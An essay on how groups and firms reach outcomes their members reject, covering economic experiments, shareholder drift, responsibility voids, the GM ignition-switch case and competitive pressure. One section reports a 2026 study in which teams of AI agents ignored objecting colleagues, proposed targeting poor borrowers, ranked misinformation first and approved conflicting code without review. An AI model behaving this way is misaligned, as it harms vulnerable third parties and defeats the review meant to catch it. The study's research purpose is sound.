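In a third version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another, knowing what those before them had done. While the donation was still intact, about 32 per cent took the money. Once someone had destroyed it, about 95 per cent took the money, and only 8 of 153 people gave up the 10 euros even though refusing could no longer save the donation. It would be harsh to blame the rest, since taking the money no longer hurt anyone. Only two groups donated in each round.

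The people who chose first could not say that the harm was already done. In the first round, 43.3 per cent of them took the money, which was not significantly more than among people deciding alone. In the second round, after most of those who had refused the money had seen others destroy the donation, 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money.

### Whether anyone endorsed the result

Nearly half of the people who decided alone were willing to kill a mouse for 10 euros. If the groups contained similar people, fewer than one group in a hundred had no such member. The model estimates that fewer people would be willing to kill eight mice, which would leave about 47 per cent of groups without a willing member, but Falk and colleagues inferred that estimate without offering anyone the choice. The experiment is good evidence that some people conditionally accept an outcome that others are willing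 to bring about, but not that any group unanimously rejected what it did.

Similar incentives can, however, produce an outcome that everyone involved rejects. Imagine that eight engineers can each earn a bonus worth 1 by approving an unsafe product, that one approval is enough to release it, and that each engineer values the moral harm of its release at 3. If they all expect one another to refuse, each knows that their own approval would release the product, so they all refuse and end up with 0. If they all expect one another to approve, each knows that refusing would not stop the release, so they all approve and end up with 1 − 3 = −2. Every engineer ranks the second result below the first, which the firm could have chosen, yet each has acted sensibly given what they expected. Unlike two firms in a price war, they could escape by agreeing to refuse, provided they trusted one another to keep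 to the agreement.

Colleagues in a firm know one another better than the strangers in Bonn did. They can talk, and a visible refusal may persuade others to refuse too. Other features of firms probably make refusal less likely. Managers can promote those who cooperate and dismiss those who do not, and the people who object most may leave or never apply. The experiments isolate the effect of not being pivotal from these influences, but they cannot show how often it matters in companies, or how strong it is compared with orders, loyalty or fear of losing a job.

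### Shareholders who vote one way and sell the other

The same problem can affect a company's owners. In Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists model a company that must choose between a clean and a dirty technology. The clean one earns a profit of π<sub>clean</sub> and does no harm. The dirty one earns more, π<sub>dirty</sub>, but does damage *d* to people outside the company. A shareholder who feels responsible for the choice gives the damage a weight λ between 0 and 1. If they own a fraction α of the shares, the dirty technology is worth α(π<sub>dirty</sub> − λ*d*) to them and the clean one is worth απ<sub>clean</sub>. The fraction α cancels, so they vote for the clean technology if

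λ > (π<sub>dirty</sub> − π<sub>clean</sub>)/*d*.

Hart and Zingales give the example of a choice between a clean technology that earns 100 dollars and a dirty one that earns 150 dollars but does 60 dollars of damage. The dirty technology brings in an extra 50 dollars, so a shareholder votes against it if λ, the weight they give to damage to others relative to profit, is more than 5/6. They must therefore care almost as much about damage to strangers as about profit. If the damage were 200 dollars, a weight above one quarter would be enough. The clean technology wins the vote if the median shareholder's weight is above the threshold.

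Now suppose that every shareholder has a weight of 0.9 and that the board plans to stay clean, so the company is worth 100 dollars. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 120. The bidder also announces that, after acquiring more than half of the shares, they will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at 110. (The two prices are illustrative, but the argument is Hart and Zingales's.) A small shareholder can reason as follows:

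1. If the bid is going to fail, selling is better, because the shares fetch 120 and will cost only 100 to buy back.
2. If the bid is going to succeed, selling is better, because the shares fetch 120 instead of 110.
3. One small holding will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds, so the seller bears almost no responsibility for the damage.

The shareholders all sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty technology and makes 30 dollars. Hart and Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for this tendency of public companies to drop social aims even when most shareholders hold them.

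The shareholders' values are the same in the vote and the sale. In a vote, the profit and the damage both depend on which side wins, so each shareholder can choose as if their vote were decisive. A seller gains privately whatever happens to the company, as with the 10 euros in Bonn, but the sale affects the damage only in the unlikely event that the seller is pivotal. A shareholder who followed Kant's principle, and acted only on a rule they could want everyone to follow, would ignore whether they were pivotal. At a price of 120, they would sell only if their weight on the damage were below one third.

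Whether the shareholders reject the result depends on how one reads the model. If they count the damage at their own weight of 0.9, the sale is worth 120 − 54 = 66 to them, well below the 100 they would have had from a clean company. But Hart and Zingales assume that people care about damage only while making a choice they feel responsible for, so afterwards the sellers feel no guilt and are 20 dollars richer. The 66 is the better measure of whether they endorse the result, because it reflects what they would choose if the decision were really theirs, but they would not necessarily regret selling.

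Rich people with strong social concerns could undo the drift by buying dirty companies and cleaning them up, but they would lose money. In the example, they would have to pay at least 150 dollars for a company worth 100 once clean, a loss of at least 50 dollars, and under the model's assumptions they would not enjoy having done good. Hart and Zingales also consider an investor who feels guilty about pollution they could have stopped, in proportion to their stake. Such an investor would bid only if their weight multiplied by their existing share of the company exceeded 5/6, so they would have to own most of it already. The result depends on these psychological assumptions. The economist David Baron reached the opposite conclusion in 2007 with a model in which people enjoy giving, so socially minded bidders do buy dirty companies.

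Some evidence supports the idea that people feel responsible mainly for choices put directly to them. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half of the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another study, between 10 and 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fundraiser might call. Neither study involved shareholders.

Hart and Zingales say that the unrestricted takeover market in their model no longer exists in the United States. Delaware court decisions have made it difficult, if not impossible, for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a price well below the original offer. Many companies can also use a "poison pill", which typically lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake grows too large. In practice, the bidder must then win a vote first, and socially minded shareholders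 can vote against the bid. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift may remain because boards and fund managers believe they have a legal duty to maximise financial value, a belief the two consider mistaken. If so, the drift now comes more from what a few professionals believe about their duties than from thousands of owners selling their shares.

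### Many hands, or none

If nobody's refusal would have changed the outcome, it may seem that nobody is responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named a related difficulty the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

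Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, applied this approach to disasters such as the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but it is easier to find people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Executives also cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake, since competent managers should expect common kinds of failure and guard against them. Thompson accepts that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm may be greater than the sum of what those people did wrong. He proposes making named individuals responsible for monitoring and repairing an organisation's structure, so that there is someone to hold to account if it fails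 again.

Pettit goes further and argues that a group may be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a "problem of no hands", but they think both Pettit and Thompson draw their conclusions too quickly.

In their later paper *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person is capable of moral choice, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable way to avoid contributing or to make contributing less likely. An action contributes causally if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The person need not have been pivotal.

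Suppose three of the eight people in a mouse group agree. None of them is pivotal, since the mice would still have died if any one of the three had refused. But each agreement was sufficient to kill the mice, so each counts as a cause, and each of the three could have refused. On Braham and van Hees's account, all three are responsible and the other five are not. The replacement argument may explain why the three agreed, but it does not excuse them. The account also helps answer the legal philosopher John Gardner's question of how people can be implicated in a wrong if they made no difference to it. Someone who thinks responsibility requires making a difference will reject the definition, but must then accept that a person who is the only one to agree is responsible, while if two people agree, neither is.

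Pettit's main example is a vote on premises, like that of the three employee-owners. Any of them could have blocked the unwanted pay sacrifice by voting against a premise they believed. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees argued that this leaves a responsibility void only if voting insincerely would be wrong. They regard such a vote as a reasonable option, so they hold the members responsible. Pettit has a fair reply, because a group that asks its members for their honest judgment can hardly blame them for giving it. Braham and van Hees also described voids that arise when everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation and so sees no way to prevent the outcome, but they thought the conditions for this were too peculiar to be a worry in committees.

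Braham and van Hees later conceded that these arguments are less convincing outside committees. Two friends who forget to agree on a meeting place may each guess wrongly and miss each other. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. Some coordination failures do serious harm, and Braham and van Hees mention one analysis that traces some poverty among Indian sharecroppers to such failures. Two departments that have to guess each other's plans could miss a safety check in the same way. If they could easily have asked each other, though, they can be responsible for not asking.

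Braham and van Hees also proved that responsibility cannot be both complete and uniform unless one person can dictate the outcome. It is complete if every feature of the result always has someone responsible for it, and uniform if everyone responsible for any feature is responsible for the same features. They illustrate the lack of uniformity with a hiring committee whose votes are tied among two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man, while the opposite is true of the member who voted for Charlie. In a company, one manager may be responsible for an impossible deadline, another for cutting the testing budget, and an engineer for approving the product, even if none of them knew what the others had done.

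## When members stay silent or see only their own part

A firm can also produce results that its members reject if they misjudge what their colleagues think, or if nobody combines what different people know. This can happen even when nobody has a bad motive or is rewarded for going along. In such cases, one honest remark or one conversation between two departments might be enough to change the result.

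### The trip to Abilene

The management scholar Jerry Harvey gave the best-known illustration in *The Abilene Paradox* (1974). On a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, a couple and the wife's parents are happily playing dominoes when her father suggests driving 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. The wife says it sounds like a great idea. Her husband dreads the drive but assumes he is the only one, so he agrees to go if her mother wants to. Her mother says of course she does. The drive is hot and dusty, and the food is bad. When they get home four hours later, they discover that all four would rather have stayed home. Even the father had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored.

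The trip was a unanimously rejected outcome, since all four ranked it below staying at home and they could easily have stayed. Each was willing to go for the sake of the others, not knowing that they did not want to go either. Unlike a participant in the mouse experiment, any of the four could probably have changed the result just by saying what they thought.

Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for a state in which most members privately reject something and wrongly believe that most others accept it. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea, traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and notes that management researchers took it up only recently. Pluralistic ignorance differs from groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised for the way close-knit groups talk themselves into agreement. In groupthink, people judge their colleagues'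 views correctly, change their own to match and generally feel good about the decision, so they endorse it, at least at the time. Groupthink can therefore explain why a group does something foolish, but not why it does something that each member privately opposes.

Vincent Bagire's *Pretended Agreement in Decision Making* (2010) describes how the staff association of Makerere University Business School in Uganda voted to support a lawsuit against the Ministry of Education, with each member contributing to the legal costs. Bagire interviewed 68 employees and found that most had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought the others strongly supported it. Some may have exaggerated their earlier doubts, as people often do when they look back on a dispute.

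### Directors who keep their doubts to themselves

Pluralistic ignorance lasts even though everyone who keeps quiet knows from their own case that silence need not mean agreement. One explanation is that people recognise their own fear of embarrassment but assume it influences others less.

Directors who overestimate how often doubters speak up can greatly underestimate how many colleagues have doubts. Suppose a director on a board of nine initially thinks that each of the other eight has an even chance of doubting the company's strategy, and then nobody objects at the meeting. If doubters speak up only one time in ten, the director should still put the chance that any given colleague has doubts at 47 per cent. But a director who believes that doubters speak up eight times in ten will lower the estimate to 17 per cent, or between one and two of the eight. If all nine have doubts and each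 speaks up one time in ten, about 39 per cent of meetings will pass in silence. All nine may leave such a meeting thinking that they are nearly alone, which makes them less likely to speak at the next one.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for this pattern by surveying outside directors (board members who do not work in the company's management) at more than 200 medium-sized American companies. They expected that when a company was doing badly, these directors would underestimate how much their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy. They would therefore raise fewer concerns in meetings, and the board would be less likely to change course. The survey data supported this account.

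The error was most common on boards whose outside directors had few friendships with one another and differed in gender, education and working background. This is the opposite of what groupthink would suggest, since Janis blamed silence on groups that were too close. The psychologist Benoît Monin told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was the most thought-provoking part of the study. He and the researchers concluded that social ties can encourage people to voice doubts or discourage them, and that nobody has yet established when each happens.

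Westphal and Bednar's study supports the claim that outside directors can jointly hold back an objection that many of them share. It does not show that boards follow strategies that every member rejects, because the chief executive who devised the strategy presumably supports it and often sits on the board. Outside directors may also share a concern without agreeing on what to do instead.

Fear of embarrassment can also silence directors who know their colleagues' views. In a 1989 survey that the economist Malenko cites, 49 per cent of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, and one of the main reasons was fear of seeming incompetent or uninformed. Some of them were probably right that they were in the minority.

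The Stanford Social Innovation Review also describes a Denver charity that campaigned in the mid-1990s for drug users to have access to clean needles. After the city council refused to legalise needle exchanges, an outspoken board member proposed running one illegally. Vice president Mary Seawell and the seven other board members were uneasy about breaking the law, but they sat through months of planning meetings without objecting. Seawell thought nobody else felt as she did. When she spoke up, several others quickly agreed with her. The member who proposed the plan did want it, so the board never rejected it unanimously. The quarrel that followed Seawell's objection was the beginning of the end for the charity.

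### What employees keep from their managers

Research on employee silence has concentrated on what employees don't tell their managers. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can characterise a whole organisation, not just its more timid members. In their account, it starts with managers who fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and create few channels for reporting problems. Employees conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, and pass this belief on to one another.

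That paper was theoretical. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them negatively, damaging relationships they valued. Forty interviews cannot establish how common silence is in firms generally, and since one occasion was enough to count, the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often these people kept quiet.

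Employees who say nothing to their boss may still know what their colleagues think. A whole team may agree that a deadline is impossible without telling the manager who set it. If she would have moved the deadline had anyone told her, the silence has produced a result that everyone rejects, including her. If she would have kept it anyway, she and her staff disagree. Interviews with employees cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the manager would have done. People commonly stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking up or because they think nobody will listen, and these reasons call for different remedies. Legal protection for whistleblowers may reduce the danger, but it doesn't help someone who expects to be ignored.

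### General Motors and the ignition switch

Even people who talk freely can miss a danger if each of them understands only part of it. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. According to Fortune (2015), the recall covered about 2.6 million cars. The company had known about the stalling since 2004.

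GM asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. He delivered his findings to GM's directors in May 2014 and summarised them for the United States Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). The table draws on that testimony and on accounts of his findings in Automotive News Europe (2014) and MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

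| Group | What they knew | What they did not know or did not connect |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer responsible for the switch | He had approved a switch below GM's own specification in 2002, and he strengthened it in 2006 | He told investigators that he had not realised it was a safety risk |
| Engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 | The key turned too easily, which could stall a moving car | The airbags would then fail to deploy, and the switch was below specification |
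| Staff who looked into airbag failures from 2007 | Airbags had failed to deploy in Cobalt crashes | The failures were related to the switch, and the switch had changed between model years |
| Top executives, including Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014 | Few details | They did not learn of the switch problem until December 2013 |

The most important mistake was that the engineers who investigated the stalling did not realise that turning the key out of "run" disabled the airbags. They also judged, wrongly in Valukas's view, that a stall in a moving car was not in itself a safety problem. GM Authority (2014) quotes his conclusion that GM staff treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience". Because they classed it as an inconvenience, any proposal to fix it had to be worth the money.

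GM had committees that were supposed to catch such mistakes. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that one of them included engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another. In February 2005 GM told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers could switch off the engine by accident and should take unnecessary items off their key rings. On 1 March engineers presented the committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

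Other proposals failed too. According to GM's chronology, which Just Auto reported, the company rejected the first set of fixes because of the time they would take, their cost and doubts about their effectiveness. It later approved a redesign of the switch, then cancelled it. Tim Murphy, chairman of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, quoted GM's explanation that "tooling cost and piece prices are too high" at the subcommittee's hearing, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*. Valukas attributes this focus on cost to the failure to understand that the switch was a safety defect.

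In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but left the part number unchanged, so later investigators were puzzled that cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records before and after the 2008 model year. When they asked him, he said he had never changed the switch. By 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be the cause, and an outside law firm had warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages. But the investigation dragged on until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the old and new switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

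Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas's conclusion about the faulty ignition switch: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility". One executive told him about "the GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves without acting on it. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* says he also found that employees were reluctant to report problems up the chain of command and uneasy about putting safety concerns on paper.

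GM originally linked 13 deaths to the switch, then set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. The fund accepted 399 of 4,343 claims, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). But Autoblog (2015) notes that Feinberg's team did not technically evaluate the crashes and disregarded any negligence by the drivers. Another factor, such as drink-driving or an unfastened seat belt, was potentially involved in 61 per cent of the accepted claims. A sound switch might therefore not have prevented all 124 deaths.

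### Whether anyone at General Motors accepted the risk

Nobody has suggested that anyone at GM aimed at these deaths, so they were at least unintended. Whether they were also unanimously rejected depends on which decision one considers. In March 2005 GM declined to improve the switch because it saw the fault as a nuisance that did not justify the cost. Had everyone involved known that the same slip of the key disabled the airbags, they would very probably have paid for the repair. On that reading, the decision to leave the switch alone counts as unanimously rejected.

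The delay after 2011 is harder to describe in this way. By then the staff involved knew about the airbag failures and had reason to suspect the switch. They presumably all wanted the investigation finished, but nobody treated it as urgent. This looks more like a conditionally accepted outcome, with each person going along with the others' delay. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse here. Braham and van Hees's exception for false but justified beliefs would hardly cover the engineers' beliefs about the airbags, since GM had designed the car and its own databases held information that would have helped to correct those beliefs.

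All this relies heavily on one investigator, Valukas, who was not a complete outsider because he chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM (Insurance Journal, 2014). In its press release, General Motors highlighted his findings that there had been no conspiracy and that no employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), an American consumer group, accused him of leaving out evidence that GM's most senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. The group's director, Ditlow, also complained in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that the investigation had not properly examined why GM passed over a safer switch design in 2001. But Fred Upton, who chaired the House committee that conducted its own inquiry, said its findings matched those of Valukas (*Opening Statement of the Honorable Fred Upton*,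 2014).

If the consumer group is right, some senior people knew enough to insist on a repair and did not, so not every informed member rejected the result. But the group's charge is about what managers thought about stalling, and it does not show that they knew about the airbags.

### The same AI model alone and in a team

Nobody can rerun GM's decisions with one engineer who knows everything, but researchers can make a similar comparison with AI models by giving the same task to one copy of a model and to a team of copies. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly studied.

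In ten of the tasks, the model acted as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on conduct that American federal agencies had punished. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer lending more profitable and mentions that its best customers are often poor households and minority communities that pay late fees and keep refinancing their loans. The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

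Each agent in a team is a copy of the model. In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director or cost specialist emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. In the software teams, a project manager divided the work among programmers, who had to approve one another's code. When the model worked alone on a proposal, the researchers gave it the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing by itself would be less likely to explain any difference between it and the team.

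Seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. For ethics, they used criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow. The researchers scored the software without graders, by counting views, false articles, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than the same model alone, for two versions of Claude.

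| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams did better for the client and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was partly due to single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned full or nearly full marks for ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original 7-point scale. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap fell to 2.27 points, so refusals explain a little over a fifth of the original gap.

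AI graders might reward cautious wording, so the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The human raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

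### Objections that did not reach the final proposal

The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work narrowed what each agent considered. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, contributed without mentioning any. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics.

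Unlike Harvey's family, some agents objected. The others ignored their emails, stopped writing to them and kept exchanging material among themselves. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore received mostly the work of those that had cooperated. Other agents accommodated the objections without changing the plan. In the bank example, an agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and offered an alternative, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed seeking customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and documenting the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. This proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

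One of the news programs resembles the GM case more closely. One agent wrote documentation stating that the program should minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88 per cent were misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a program written by a single agent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the division of the task, since neither agent could see the other's work. It may have been a misunderstanding. Ranking suspicious articles first would make sense in a tool for fact-checkers, and nothing in the code suggests that the agent chose to spread falsehoods to gain views.

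Reviewers did not reliably catch such problems, although every piece of work in the software teams needed approval. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each can assume that ethics is someone else's job. They conclude that adding review alone does not solve the problem. The transcripts are good evidence that review can fail, but measuring how much it helps would require comparing otherwise identical teams with and without it.

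Changing the shape of the team made little difference. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat structures or random connections. The agents' instructions mattered more, and teams scored better on ethics when fewer agents had been told to ignore it.

### How far the AI result extends

The gap depends strongly on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, mainly because the teams improved. In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more cautious both alone and in a team, so the gap stayed the same size. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models did not show the same general pattern. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so a single agent usually did the job better.

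The newest of the five models, Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025 and was almost a year old by October 2026, so the results do not establish whether teams of current models behave the same way. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that the gaps may be smaller in current models, but the results on the news task make this less certain.

The researchers also designed the tasks so that business goals and ethics would conflict. In the software tasks, no solution could fully satisfy both. The experiment shows what can happen when such a conflict exists, but not how often a working team would face one. The ethics scores measure agreement with a developer's published standard, which Shen and colleagues present as a minimum rather than a full account of ethical behaviour.

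Even so, the comparison controls for who the members are, which studies of human firms can rarely do. A company that behaves badly may have hired people who were willing to behave badly, or driven out those who were not. Here every team member was a copy of the same model, which usually produced something more ethical when it did the whole task alone. The Opus 4.1 proposals are therefore fairly close to conditionally accepted outcomes, at least for the agents that saw the problem and carried on. For agents that saw only a revenue forecast, the harm was merely unintended. Human employees could produce worse outcomes than these agents because they can fear losing their jobs, or better ones because they can talk informally, remember past scandals and resign.

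### Groups of people compared with individuals

Experiments with people also tend to find that groups behave worse than individuals, though for other reasons. Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003). Individuals or groups played games in which each side could gain at the other's expense but both did better if they cooperated, as in a price war between two firms. Groups dealing with groups were generally more competitive than individuals dealing with individuals. The difference was larger when the members of a group had to make a joint decision, when the players could communicate freely and when their interests conflicted sharply. Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to groups' greater greed and greater fear of the other side.

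In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig had participants watch a die roll on a screen and report the number. The reported number determined how much they earned, so they could make money by lying. People lied considerably more often after an online chat with the other members of a small group than when they decided alone, whether or not their lies also earned money for the others. In the chats, people offered more arguments for lying than for honesty, and afterwards they thought fewer people expected honesty.

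Neither body of work supports the idea that groups do what their members reject. The people who lied after a chat had mostly persuaded one another that lying was acceptable, so they endorsed what they did. A group that competes harder out of greed is also getting what its members want. The groups studied were small, and their members were equals with the same information, no boss to fear and no specialised jobs. Conversation would have kept Harvey's family at home and might have saved lives at GM, because people would have learned something they did not know. In the lying experiment, everyone already knew the number on the die, and they learned from the conversation that others were willing to lie about it.

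## When competition leaves a firm little choice

A firm's members may know the facts, speak freely and agree on what they want to do, and still do something else because of their rivals. The two firms in the price war were in this position. Some people go further and say that competition leaves firms no real choice, so what their members want hardly matters.

### Survival without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how firms could come to behave as if they were pursuing profit even if nobody in them knew how to do so. Firms survive only if they make profits, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are those on that road, who look far-sighted but picked it by luck.

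By this reasoning, an industry can change predictably even if no manager changes anything. Suppose wages rise and every manager keeps the same workforce. The firms that already used less labour have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before. If a safety precaution costs money and brings none in, the same process would reduce the number of firms that take it, even if every manager in the industry approved of the precaution.

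Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible profits, and that it only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be lazy. He expected managers to copy successful firms, but he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best policy. He compared them to a near-sighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and never reaches the top of the mound. He also warned that a firm may survive for a long time by chance. If a million pairs of Parisians tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire the article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise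 profit.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection works only if firms keep and pass on whatever made them successful. A firm that stumbles on a profitable policy without knowing why it works may drop it the next year, and rivals cannot copy the policy if they cannot identify it. Winter also pointed out that selection is weak where competition is weak.

In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that even where firms do fail, the survivors need not be profit maximisers. In their model, earnings are uncertain and a firm fails when its reserves run out. Owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends withdraw money once reserves are large enough, so the firm eventually has a run of losses it cannot cover.

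A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a firm has reserves of 3 million, and each year it gains 1 million with probability 0.6 or loses 1 million with probability 0.4. If it never pays a dividend, its chance of ever running out of money is (0.4/0.6)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30 per cent. If it pays out everything above 3 million, it is certain to fail eventually, after about 21 years on average. In an industry that began with equal numbers of both kinds, more than 99 per cent of the firms left after a century would be ones that never paid dividends. Selection therefore favours whatever helps a firm survive, which may not be what makes its owners richest.

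### How competition can wear down scruples

Competition can also change what firms do without closing any of them. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and, as with most things, will pay more for it when they are richer. If one manufacturer cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its price. Its rivals have to match the price, so their owners' incomes fall and the owners become less willing to pay for ethical conduct. Some of them then hire children too.

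An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge a lower tariff saves money, so competing importers come under pressure to do the same. An importer who has to pay a bribe on top of the full tariff is worse off and has a reason to go to the police. Competition between importers should therefore spread only the kind of bribery that cheats the government. But officials who have to buy their posts may need both kinds to recover what they paid.

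Shleifer applies similar reasoning to high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. During the technology bubble around 2000, a company with an inflated share price could use its shares to buy others, while a company with honest accounts risked being bought itself. His examples show how competition could spread conduct that people usually blame on greed, but he does not measure how much of it competition caused. He expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for ethical behaviour and law enforcement.

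### "Meditations on Moloch"

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known popular version of this argument in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He describes a general pattern in which competitors discover that they can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the others must copy them or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead, and all of them have lost what they valued. One of his examples is a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals if he did.

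Alexander does not think any such being exists. He writes that imagining the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one. His essay therefore supports the claim that people jointly produce outcomes they reject, but not the idea that a firm or a market has a will of its own.

He also lists four restraints on the process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination through laws and customs. A coffee plantation cannot let its coffee become undrinkable or pay so little that its workers leave. But if a rare bird lives on the land and neither the customers nor the workers care about it, competition gives the owner no reason to protect it. Alexander fears that technology will weaken the first three.

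Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander's essay seems to assume completely selfish people, and that making them even 5 per cent less selfish would allow a more hopeful conclusion. This is a good answer where a little goodwill is enough to keep people from cheating one another, but a weaker one for the clothing manufacturer, who is already generous and still faces bankruptcy. The greater problem with Alexander's essay is that its examples, which range from rats on an island to the American Congress, have different structures, and some of these traps are much easier to escape than others.

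### A race between two firms

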